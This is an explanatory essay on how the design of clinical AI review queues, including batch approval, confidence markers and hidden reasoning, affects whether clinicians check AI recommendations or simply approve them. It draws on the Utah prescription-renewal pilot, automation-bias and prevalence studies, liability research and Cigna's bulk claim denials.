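# How the design of clinical review queues leads clinicians to approve or to check AI recommendations

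## Clinical review queues and the two ways of working through them

A clinical review queue is a list of AI recommendations awaiting a clinician's decision. An item might be a drafted reply to a patient, a prescription to renew, a photograph of pills to confirm or a scan to read. The clinician accepts, changes or rejects each one. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes this as the clinician's move from decision-maker to AI reviewer. It adds that the arrangement assumes people will review effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. The layout of the screen may help determine when clinicians look into an item and when they just approve it.

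### One refill request

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI chatbot run by the company Doctronic under a state pilot programme. The patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The chatbot confirms in a national pharmacy database that a valid prescription exists, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). It then either recommends a renewal or passes the patient to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request during the pilot's first phase.

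Suppose the medicine is chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure that is on the Utah list, and the patient has collected it regularly for three years. Two weeks ago she was in hospital with low sodium, a known side effect, and the doctor who discharged her stopped the drug. That decision is recorded in the hospital's electronic record, but the pharmacy database holds only what pharmacies have dispensed, so the prescription still looks active there. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a full health record may include laboratory results, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses and discharge summaries, which a fill history does not reliably contain. The patient does not mention the hospital stay, perhaps because nobody asked in a way that brought it to mind, and the AI recommends renewing the prescription for another 90 days.

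If the doctor reviewing the item approves it, the pharmacy fills it, the patient resumes the drug, and her sodium may fall again. If the doctor asks for a recent blood test first, the doctor will probably catch the error.

People who act on an approval can rarely tell whether the clinician checked the recommendation first. In *Community pharmacists' views*, a survey about a national system for sending prescriptions electronically, some pharmacists complained that they could not tell whether a doctor or a receptionist had sent a repeat prescription. No AI was involved, but the same problem applies to AI recommendations, because a prescription looks the same to the pharmacist whether or not anyone opened the chart.

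The click also has legal consequences. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on simulated consultations in which UK clinicians used a mock AI tool with actors as patients. Clinicians and patient representatives agreed that the clinician would be liable for harm, and the paper's legal analysis largely supports this view under current UK law. The paper uses the term "liability sink" for a clinician whom a company places as the final checkpoint and who absorbs the blame for faults that other people built in earlier.

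### The main kinds of queue

Refill queues differ in what they show the reviewer. Before a project that began in 2022, renewal requests at Mayo Clinic sites reached primary care doctors without the latest blood pressure, office visit or laboratory results, according to *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool*. Penn Medicine, a large health system in Philadelphia, uses fixed rules (not AI) to check the chart for a recent visit, up-to-date tests and values in range. The reviewer sees satisfied rules in green and failed ones in red, its staff write in *Leveraging and Improving Refill Protocols at Your Health System*. Errors missed in refill review can last a long time, because patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years", as Utah's medical licensing board wrote in a letter quoted by News From The States.

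In a message queue, the clinician sees the patient's question and a drafted answer, and can usually open the chart in a click or two. A missed error becomes advice the patient follows at home, such as waiting out a symptom that needed a visit. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025, many of them using GPT-4, which is now an old model. In live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing.

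In pharmacy pill verification, software compares an image of the dispensed pills with a reference image for the drug on the label, and the pharmacist confirms or rejects the match. The pharmacist has both images at hand to compare, but missing an error can mean that a patient takes the wrong drug or strength.

Imaging worklists give the reviewer more evidence than any other queue, because the radiologist has the scan and often earlier scans. The software flags suspicious findings and may move those patients up the list. If it overlooks a bleed or a tumour and the radiologist does too, treatment comes late. A false alarm that the radiologist accepts can lead to needless tests.

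Insurance authorisation differs from the other queues because the reviewer works for the payer and never meets the patient. An AI system may recommend approving or denying a treatment, and the reviewer judges the recommendation from the information the prescriber's office sent. For one class of diabetes drugs at Cleveland Clinic, that information consisted of laboratory values, medication history, diagnosis and allergies. A wrong denial delays or blocks care, while a wrong approval may cost the insurer money and expose the patient to an unsuitable treatment.

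### Clearing and interrogating

A reviewer can work through any of these lists by clearing items or by interrogating them. Clearing an item means disposing of it without examining the evidence behind the recommendation. Interrogating it means comparing the recommendation with the patient's data or other evidence before deciding. The distinction depends on what the reviewer does, not how long the review takes.

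Software can easily record how long a clinician spends on an item, but that time doesn't reliably show whether the clinician interrogated the item or cleared it. According to figures the Penn team cites, primary care doctors receive between 10 and 25 refill requests a day and spend about 30 minutes on them, or between one and three minutes each. Some of that time may go on finding the right screen. A doctor who knows the patient can interrogate a request in five seconds by glancing at last week's potassium result before approving, while another doctor might leave a request open for two minutes while answering the phone, then clear it with a click.

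Clearing is sometimes reasonable. At Penn, a nurse can filter the list for requests that satisfy every rule and approve them quickly, with a doctor's cosignature. The Penn team reasons that software has already checked these requests against the rules. That is a fair point for the facts the rules cover, because software will compare a potassium value with a threshold more consistently than a tired person will. But if the nurse approves the requests without reading the conditions, no human has examined the evidence, and anything outside the rules goes unexamined unless another safeguard covers it. For example, Penn's refill rules leave out drug interactions because a separate alert handles them. The hospital's decision to stop chlorthalidone could also fall outside the rules if it never reached the clinic's record.

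It is hard to say how often clinicians clear ordinary refill requests without checking them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asserts that covering clinicians often approve refills with limited review of recent tests or changes in the patient's condition, but it cites only one trade-journal article and acknowledges that precise national data on the depth of review are limited. *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care*, a paper on Finland's electronic system, treats renewal as a chance for a doctor to evaluate whether a long-term treatment is still appropriate.

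### Four possible outcomes

Whichever way the clinician works, the decision on a single item ends in one of four places. The examples come from the refill queue.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects or corrects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Correct acceptance: the patient gets a suitable refill | Underreliance: the patient waits or goes without |
| AI wrong | Overreliance: the patient takes a drug that should have stopped | Caught error: the mistake ends at the screen |

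Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring a right one. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops or corrects. It uses only the bottom row, so a reviewer who stops 15 of 20 wrong recommendations has a catch rate of 75%, however many right ones pass through. A drafted message can contain several errors, and a clinician may fix one and send the rest, so it makes sense to count each error in a message separately.

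Automation bias is a person's tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching for evidence themselves. It is not one of the four outcomes, but it makes one of them, overreliance, more likely. AHRQ associates it particularly with time pressure and heavy workload. Overreliance can also occur without automation bias. For example, the doctor in the chlorthalidone case might interrogate the recommendation by searching the chart carefully, but still miss the error because the hospital's note never arrived.

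Underreliance deserves as much attention as overreliance, even though refusing a recommendation can feel safe. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error but would not help patients. A patient whose refill is delayed, for example, may stop taking the medicine.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Doctronic has said publicly that its results show 97% agreement with human doctors. That figure alone doesn't establish that the AI is performing well or that the doctors are approving its recommendations without checking them.

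Take 1,000 recommendations and three doctors, each of whom approves 970.

- Doctor A faces 30 wrong recommendations, compares every item with the chart and rejects exactly those 30. The catch rate is 100%.
- Doctor B also faces 30 wrong ones but reads nothing and rejects 30 items at random. On average only one of the rejected items is wrong, so about 29 errors reach patients and the catch rate is about 3%.
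- Doctor C has a worse AI, with 100 wrong recommendations. This doctor rejects the 30 most obvious and approves the other 70. The catch rate is 30%.

All three have an approval rate of 97%. In general, if *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *r* the share of right recommendations that the clinician rejects, then

approval rate = 1 − [*w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *r*]

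A single approval rate is not enough to determine three unknowns. A rate of 97% rules out a doctor who approves everything, but little else. Finding the catch rate requires identifying which recommendations were wrong by some means other than the approvals.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the first doctor to review each case agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. A second doctor reviewed the rest and approved about two thirds of them (six of the nine percentage points). The 97% figure for Utah counts every renewal that either doctor found appropriate. On this account, renewals that the first doctor approved got no second review, so the procedure could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on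 the information that the AI had gathered, so if a discharge note was missing, they would not have seen it either.

Some signs suggest that these doctors did think about the cases they reviewed. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the 9% of cases where they withheld approval, they wanted more information, such as confirmatory laboratory results. They also judged 31% of the AI's referrals to a doctor to be overly cautious. Doctors who approved every case would not have produced this pattern, but it doesn't show how many of the approved 91% they had checked.

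How physicians work through the queue matters because Utah wants to use their agreement with the AI to evaluate it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) invited the medical board to judge the system by how often it agrees with physicians. The State of Utah's slides for the board, *Healthcare AI*, reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Agreement is decent evidence about the AI if the physicians checked each item, but if they approved items just to clear the queue, it mostly repeats the AI's own output. Two reviewers with the same incomplete file can also agree with each other and both be wrong.

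An outside check is more informative, and Utah has begun one with ten volunteer clinicians. Nonalgorithmic reports that 13 of the renewals under review raised safety concerns, and that both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on each of them.

### Three parts of the screen

Approval rates are weak evidence of whether clinicians check AI recommendations. Three features of the interface may encourage or discourage checking.

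The first design features that lead clinicians to approve are controls for fast approval, especially batch approval, in which one action accepts several recommendations. In the chlorthalidone case, a doctor who selects forty refills and presses one button never reaches a point where opening the chart would be the natural next step. At Penn, 58% of all refill requests satisfied every rule, 24% failed at least one and 18% had no applicable set of rules. The Penn team makes the reasonable counterargument that quick approval of the passing requests leaves clinicians more time for the others. Whether patients benefit overall depends on how many of the passing requests contain errors, and on whether clinicians spend the time saved on the remaining requests.

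A confidence marker is a number, colour, word or chart that shows how sure the AI is of a recommendation. It could help a reviewer decide where to look, provided it has good calibration, meaning that stated confidence agrees with the share of recommendations that prove right. It could also steer attention away from the wrong item. An AI that has never received the discharge note has no reason to be unsure about the refill, and might mark it 98%. (Penn's green and red labels report whether a rule passed and are not confidence markers, though a hurried reader could easily take green to mean "safe".)

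A queue can also hide the AI's reasoning, either by leaving it out or by showing it only after a click. A line beside the chlorthalidone recommendation reading "based on pharmacy fills and patient answers; no laboratory results available" would let the doctor see at once that laboratory results were missing. The same line behind a click would help only a doctor who already had some doubt. Clinicians do seem to want this sort of information. In the UK simulations by Lawton and colleagues, they generally preferred the version of the tool that gave relevant information, such as risk scores, without a recommendation, and one asked where the numbers came from. This preference does not show that they catch more errors when they have the information, and a fluent explanation of a wrong recommendation might well persuade them to accept it.

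## Why checking falls away when most recommendations are right

A clinician who checks every item in a queue will find that most of the checks change nothing, because most of the recommendations were right. Each check still takes time. It is worth making when

*w* × *d* × *H* > *t*

where *w* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check finds the error, *H* is the harm that finding it avoids, and *t* is the cost of the reviewer's time. Harm and time need a common unit, and the example below uses minutes of a doctor's time for both.

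### Two hundred items in fifty minutes

Suppose a doctor opens a queue of 200 refill recommendations. The AI is right 98% of the time, so four of them are wrong, though the doctor doesn't know which. To check one properly, the doctor has to open the chart and compare the recommendation with recent results and notes, which takes 45 seconds. Checking all 200 would take two and a half hours, but the doctor has only 50 minutes.

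If a proper check catches four out of five errors, each check has a 1.6% chance of catching one (0.02 × 0.8), and the doctor will spend about 47 minutes checking for each error caught. By the formula, checking is worthwhile whenever a missed error does more harm than losing 47 minutes of the doctor's time. A hospital readmission for low sodium clearly does more harm than that, so the doctor should check every item.

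Fifty minutes is enough for 66 checks at 45 seconds each. If the doctor picks those items at random and approves the rest unread, the expected catch rate is about 26%, and there is roughly a one in five chance that all four errors are in the unread part. Spreading the time evenly gives 15 seconds an item, which may be enough to read the recommendation but not to open the chart. Each check would be worth the time it takes, but the doctor can't check every item, so even a diligent doctor with no mistaken faith in the AI approves most of the queue without a full check.

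Hospitals may also be counting on AI to save time. The Centre for Personalised Medicine's *Impact of AI in diagnostics and pathology* (2026) warns that the expected efficiency gains in reading images may shrink if clinicians feel obliged to re-check the AI's work.

A more accurate AI makes each check look less worthwhile, even though any error it does make is just as bad for the patient. If it were right 99.5% of the time, the queue would contain one error, and catching it would take over three hours of checking on average.

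### How the screen changes the sum

The layout of the queue can change which items the doctor checks, though not how often the AI is wrong. If a confidence marker placed all four errors among the 66 items the doctor has time to check, the catch rate would rise from 26% to 80%. If it placed them among the other 134, the doctor would catch none, which is worse than choosing items at random. Layout also can't make a mistake less harmful, but highlighting the drugs for which a mistake is most dangerous helps the doctor use limited checks on them.

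A doctor's chance of finding an error depends on the evidence available to them. Showing on screen which data the AI lacked could raise that chance, but not if the same data is missing from the chart.

Checking time is probably the easiest term to change. If the screen put the latest blood results and any recent hospital stay beside each recommendation, a proper check might take 15 seconds instead of 45, and the doctor could check all 200 in the 50 minutes. Batch approval has the opposite effect, because the doctor cares about how much longer a check takes than approving without one. Looking at the evidence adds little time when the doctor already has to open each item to approve it, but nearly all of the checking time is extra when one button approves forty items.

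### What happens as the AI improves

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long a sensible reviewer should spend looking for errors. In the model, longer checks find more errors, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. Suppose an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it is missed. Checking is then not worthwhile if the AI's error rate is below 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

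Above that threshold, a reviewer who knows the true error rate should spend about 12 minutes on each draft from an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, and about four minutes if it is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases 0.85% of the drafts go out with an error, because the shorter checks offset the whole safety gain from the better AI. Making drafts easier to check does reduce the errors that escape, which fits with experiments in which people weighed the effort of checking against the stakes.

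The model also estimates how much time a reviewer loses by trusting the AI too much. With the same figures and an AI that is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value appears to save 12 minutes a task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers checking AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. No people took part, so the test is better evidence for the model's logic than for what a doctor will do.

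A doctor would also find it hard to learn the true error rate from experience. Carefully checking 50 refills without finding a mistake rules out only error rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence, but a doctor who has done so may well feel that the AI is safe.

Lijo's reviewer weighs the full harm of a missed error, but in a clinic most of that harm falls on the patient. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers a reviewer who responds to pay. The accuracy of the final output is 1 − *w*(1 − *c*), where *w* is the AI's error rate and *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches. A perfect reviewer can add two percentage points of accuracy when the AI is right 98% of the time, but only 0.2 points when it is right 99.8% of the time. If pay depends on accuracy alone, the reward for checking shrinks as the AI's error rate falls, and the pay needed to sustain any effort grows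 without limit.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described an earlier version of this problem, the "human-AI contracting paradox", which Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises. These results are theoretical. Clinicians have reasons to check besides pay, including concern for their patients, but a clinic that rewards them only for keeping the queue accurate and fast gives them little extra reason to check.

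### Long sessions and rare errors

Reviewers' attention may also slip without their deciding to check less. People detect less the longer they spend on a monitoring task, an effect called the vigilance decrement. During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. In the experiments that followed, Mackworth asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour.

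A large study of clinical work did not find the same thing. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed screening mammograms from over a million women, read by 360 experts. The experts detected a steady share of cancers over as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Over those cases, the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, which meant fewer false alarms, and their reading time fell from 74 seconds a case to 55.

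This is good evidence that a clinician who gets faster during a session isn't necessarily getting careless. But these readers were searching images for cancer, not reviewing an AI's recommendations. They also chose their own pace and breaks, which a doctor with 50 minutes for 200 refills has much less freedom to do. An earlier Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss found a small fall in cancers detected over the first 100 cases, though it could not count the cancers that readers missed.

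AHRQ uses "vigilance decrement" in a slightly different sense, to mean that clinicians become less watchful because an AI rarely errs. This is closer to the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%.

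Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a breast screening service. With these added, about 1% of the service's cases showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The comparison is imperfect because not all of the clinic's radiologists took part in the laboratory session, and those who did knew they were in a study, though one might expect people to try harder when they think a real patient is waiting.

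Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that people who seldom see a target stop searching sooner and become less willing to call a doubtful case positive. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 members of the public.

If 2% of the recommendations in a refill queue were wrong, errors would be about as rare as the cancers in Evans's clinic. Reviewers would probably miss a larger share of the errors than they would if half the recommendations were wrong. This is an inference, because Evans and colleagues counted missed cancers, not missed AI errors.

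The nearest evidence on AI errors comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment outside medicine with people overseeing AI agents. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but a single correct task may have been enough to undo the warning effect of the failure.

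*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examines both prevalence and AI advice. Three radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The original screening readers had caught 61% of these cancers, while the study readers, faced with a much higher proportion of cancer, caught 81%. Six weeks later they read the same images with an AI tuned for ordinary screening, and caught 75%. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found on their own and found 16 that they had missed. Their false alarms fell sharply, and the average time for two readers to assess a case fell from 21 seconds to 13. The study shows that AI advice can make experienced readers faster and more accurate on healthy patients while they miss more disease. It doesn't show how radiologists treat an AI that is nearly always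 right, because this one missed 31% of the cancers on its own.

### Following wrong advice

The AI was also far from perfect in an experiment on pathologists. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

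The researchers counted a case of automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for DNA testing, and the expert then moved to the wrong side in agreement with a wrong AI prediction. This happened in 38 of 560 AI-aided estimates, or about 7%. The 560 include estimates where the AI was right, so the experts must have given in to wrong advice more than 7% of the time. In 29 other cases, correct advice turned a wrong answer into a right one. The AI also reduced the experts' average error.

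Automation bias was equally frequent with and without time pressure, at 19 cases in 280 estimates each, though with so few cases the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. But the mistakes were larger under the countdown, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. Across all the AI-aided estimates, the experts also moved further towards the AI's figure when time was short. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes might be normal variation in a difficult visual estimate. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that time pressure in practice comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown. A ten-second limit on one image therefore does not closely reproduce the pressure of having 200 refills to review before the end of the day.

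*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), published in PLOS Digital Health, tested whether clinicians learn to distrust a bad AI by seeing what happens to their patients. In two experiments with 223 physicians in total, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless because both groups responded identically.

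In the first experiment, the drug worked, and 70% of patients recovered with it compared with 20% without it. The 105 physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness for the two groups at about 70 and 51 on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer for both was 50. In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered whether they took it or not. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47, when the right answer for both was zero.

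Part of the explanation may be that the physicians' own choices limited what they saw. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated on average, so they had very little to compare the treated patients with. A review queue would give even less feedback, since a doctor who approves a bad refill may never hear about a resulting hospital admission.

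The experiment also exposes a gap in the cost formula. The outcomes appeared on the screen without any effort from the physicians, and most still failed to use them to correct the AI, so making evidence easy to get may not be enough. But the physicians knew nothing else about the disease, the drug or the AI, so deferring to the label at first was fairly reasonable. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't fully separate bias from sensible deference. The physicians' ratings are harder to justify, because each physician had seen 60 outcomes by then.

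### Ignoring right advice

Dermatologists in Germany made the opposite mistake far more often. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 24 skin lesions to each of 223 dermatologists. The dermatologists first rated how likely each lesion was to be malignant, then saw the AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was about 80% accurate and arranged for it to be wrong on five of the 24 lesions.

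When the AI was right and the dermatologist was wrong, the dermatologist switched to the correct answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the AI was wrong and the dermatologist was right, the dermatologist gave up the correct answer in 82 of 569 cases (14%). The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 63% to 65%. They would have scored 79% by accepting every AI answer.

Approving every AI recommendation would therefore have been more accurate here than careful judgement, which counts against the assumption that more human scrutiny is always safer. The scoring somewhat exaggerates how reluctant the dermatologists were to follow the AI, because an answer near the middle of the scale counted as wrong even when the dermatologist had moved a good way towards the AI's recommendation.

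In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues surveyed 61 UK consultant cardiologists, who similarly said that when an AI contradicted them they would keep confidence in their own judgement and look for more tests, data or a second opinion. They were predicting their own behaviour, and were not working through a long list at the time.

Other clinicians have followed wrong AI recommendations much more often. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and in about three quarters of its false alarms. They used the AI while reading the images, whereas the dermatologists had already committed to an answer. That may explain some of the difference, but the tasks and the readers also differed.

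### How a queue differs from these experiments

None of the three main experiments closely resembles the refill example.

| | How often the AI was wrong | Did clinicians give their own answer first? | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half the images | Yes, at least two weeks earlier | 20 |
| Vinas and colleagues | The labels carried no information | No | 60 |
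| Küper and colleagues | 5 of 24 | Yes, just before seeing the advice | 24 |
| Refill example | 4 of 200 | No | 200 |

The most important difference is probably whether the doctor has an opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation. A dermatologist who has just called a lesion benign has an opinion to defend and will easily notice if the AI disagrees. A doctor opening a refill queue usually has no opinion about the next item until they read the recommendation, so to disagree they must first find a reason. The stubbornness that Küper and colleagues observed could therefore disappear in a queue, even among the same doctors.

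The evidence is also easier to reach in a diagnostic experiment, where the lesion or tissue image fills the screen and the task is to look at it. In a refill queue, the recommendation is on the screen, but the evidence may be in another part of the record, and clinicians can approve the item without opening that part. The participants in the experiments also didn't have another 180 items waiting. I expect these differences to push clinicians in a queue towards overreliance, but the experiments didn't measure how far.

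### What a lawsuit would reward

A wrong approval mainly harms the patient, and liability is one way to make the reviewer bear some of the consequences. However, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a November Axios report, describes research suggesting that liability could encourage reviewers to agree with the AI rather than check its recommendations.

*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Michael Bernstein of Brown and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases, in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied what participants heard about AI. In the brain bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, and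 half did when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had found what the radiologist missed, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case.

For a radiologist, then, the worst legal position is to overrule an AI that turns out to be right. Correctly overruling a false alarm brings no matching legal benefit, because a patient who comes to no harm has no reason to sue. The legally safest course may be to accept the flag and order another scan, and Bernstein worries about this sort of defensive medicine. A doctor who rejects a recommendation to refill a prescription could face similar reasoning if the patient then has a stroke for lack of the drug. No one in these studies asked jurors about refills, though, and jurors might be more lenient toward a doctor who had paused to ask for a blood test.

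Jurors judged the radiologist less harshly when they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share of jurors siding with the patient from a half to a third.

The order of work also affected how jurors judged the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI again found a bleed that the radiologist missed. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result.

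That gives clinicians a legal reason to form their own view first, but a doctor with 50 minutes for 200 items doesn't have time to do so. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws could make it less risky to disagree with an AI. If they also protected doctors who approved items unread, they would remove one of their reasons to check.

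## Batch approval, preselected actions and the order of the queue

A doctor with 200 refill requests to review in 50 minutes cannot open most of the charts. The controls on the screen affect which requests go unread and what happens to them.

### Select all, then sign

In a queue with batch approval, each row has a tick box, and another box at the top ticks them all. A row might give the patient's name, the drug, the dose and the AI's recommendation. The doctor signs once to approve every ticked row.

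Batch approval can save a lot of time. If opening and approving an item takes five seconds, 200 items take nearly 17 minutes, a third of the doctor's available time. The doctor could use those minutes to do about 22 more full chart checks. A doctor who has already looked at the evidence also loses nothing by signing once at the end. But the same button lets a doctor approve every item without looking at any evidence.

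The number of extra errors that batch approval lets through depends on whether the errors are visible on the row or only in the chart. Suppose one of the four wrong refills is for ten times the patient's usual dose, which most doctors would notice on the row, and the other three look normal until someone opens the chart. A doctor who approves items one at a time without opening any charts should still catch the first, or 25% of the errors, while a doctor who selects all and signs catches none. The chlorthalidone refill gets through in both cases. Batch approval therefore does the most harm when the rows themselves contain useful warnings, and makes less difference when doctors were already approving single items without really checking them.

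### Cigna's batches of denials

The best-documented example of doctors signing in bulk is PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a process used by Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Software compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it medically necessary. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company, to sign off the denial.

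PxDx is a rule-based matching algorithm, not a language model, and it doesn't learn from data, but it still produces a queue of recommendations for doctors to approve. Accepting one means refusing to pay, so overreliance results in wrong denials.

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. At 45 seconds a claim, it would have taken 3,750 hours. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the two months. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took "all of 10 seconds".

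Signing denials in bulk made it cheap for Cigna to refuse small claims. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which passed through a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims than to review them. In 2014, for example, before Cigna added a certain nerve test to PxDx, it was paying every claim for the test without review. Its officials estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year, also signed without anyone reading the claims, and save about $2.4 million in medical costs.

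Nick van Terheyden's case shows the kind of error that code matching can produce. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test in 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, calling the test "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. The first denial was one of roughly 60,000 that the same medical director signed in a month. Batch approval alone may not fully explain the error, since the second doctor considered the case separately and still got it wrong.

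### What Cigna disputes

Cigna says PxDx is a way to pay doctors faster. It says the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and 94% of the claims are paid automatically. If that rate held in early 2022, the 300,000 denials came from about five million claims. The review happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from receiving care. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and patients who used an in-network provider should not receive a bill.

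Cigna also rejects the description of its doctors' work. Unmatched claims go to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time, according to the company's account in Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before they approved a denial.

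The two accounts are closer than they first appear. Cigna's list of what the doctors looked at does not include the patient's medical record. Comparing a diagnosis code with a coverage policy mostly repeats what the software has just done. That check could reveal a fault in the software, but it could not identify a patient whose history justifies an unusual test. Even a true average of ten seconds a claim would leave little time to find and read a chart.

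A Cigna (2023) statement describes PxDx as software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. Software that matches codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though Cigna's claim that PxDx isn't AI is more defensible.

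Nobody has published the share of PxDx denials that were wrong. Appeals are little help in estimating it, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. According to a later ProPublica report, patients appealed about one in five denials of advance approval under Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans and won about 80% of those appeals. But people probably appeal when they have a strong case, and these requests went through a different process, so the 80% can't be applied to PxDx.

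### The lawsuit and California's new law

Cigna members sued in July 2023. Their plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' use of PxDx met that requirement. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected the argument. The judge held that the plan's wording does not allow an algorithm to make the decision while a medical director only "pushes the button".

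At that stage the judge had to accept the members' factual allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish that Cigna's doctors only pushed a button. The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the members had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six members lost their remaining claims after Cigna produced uncontradicted evidence that their denials had not gone through PxDx.

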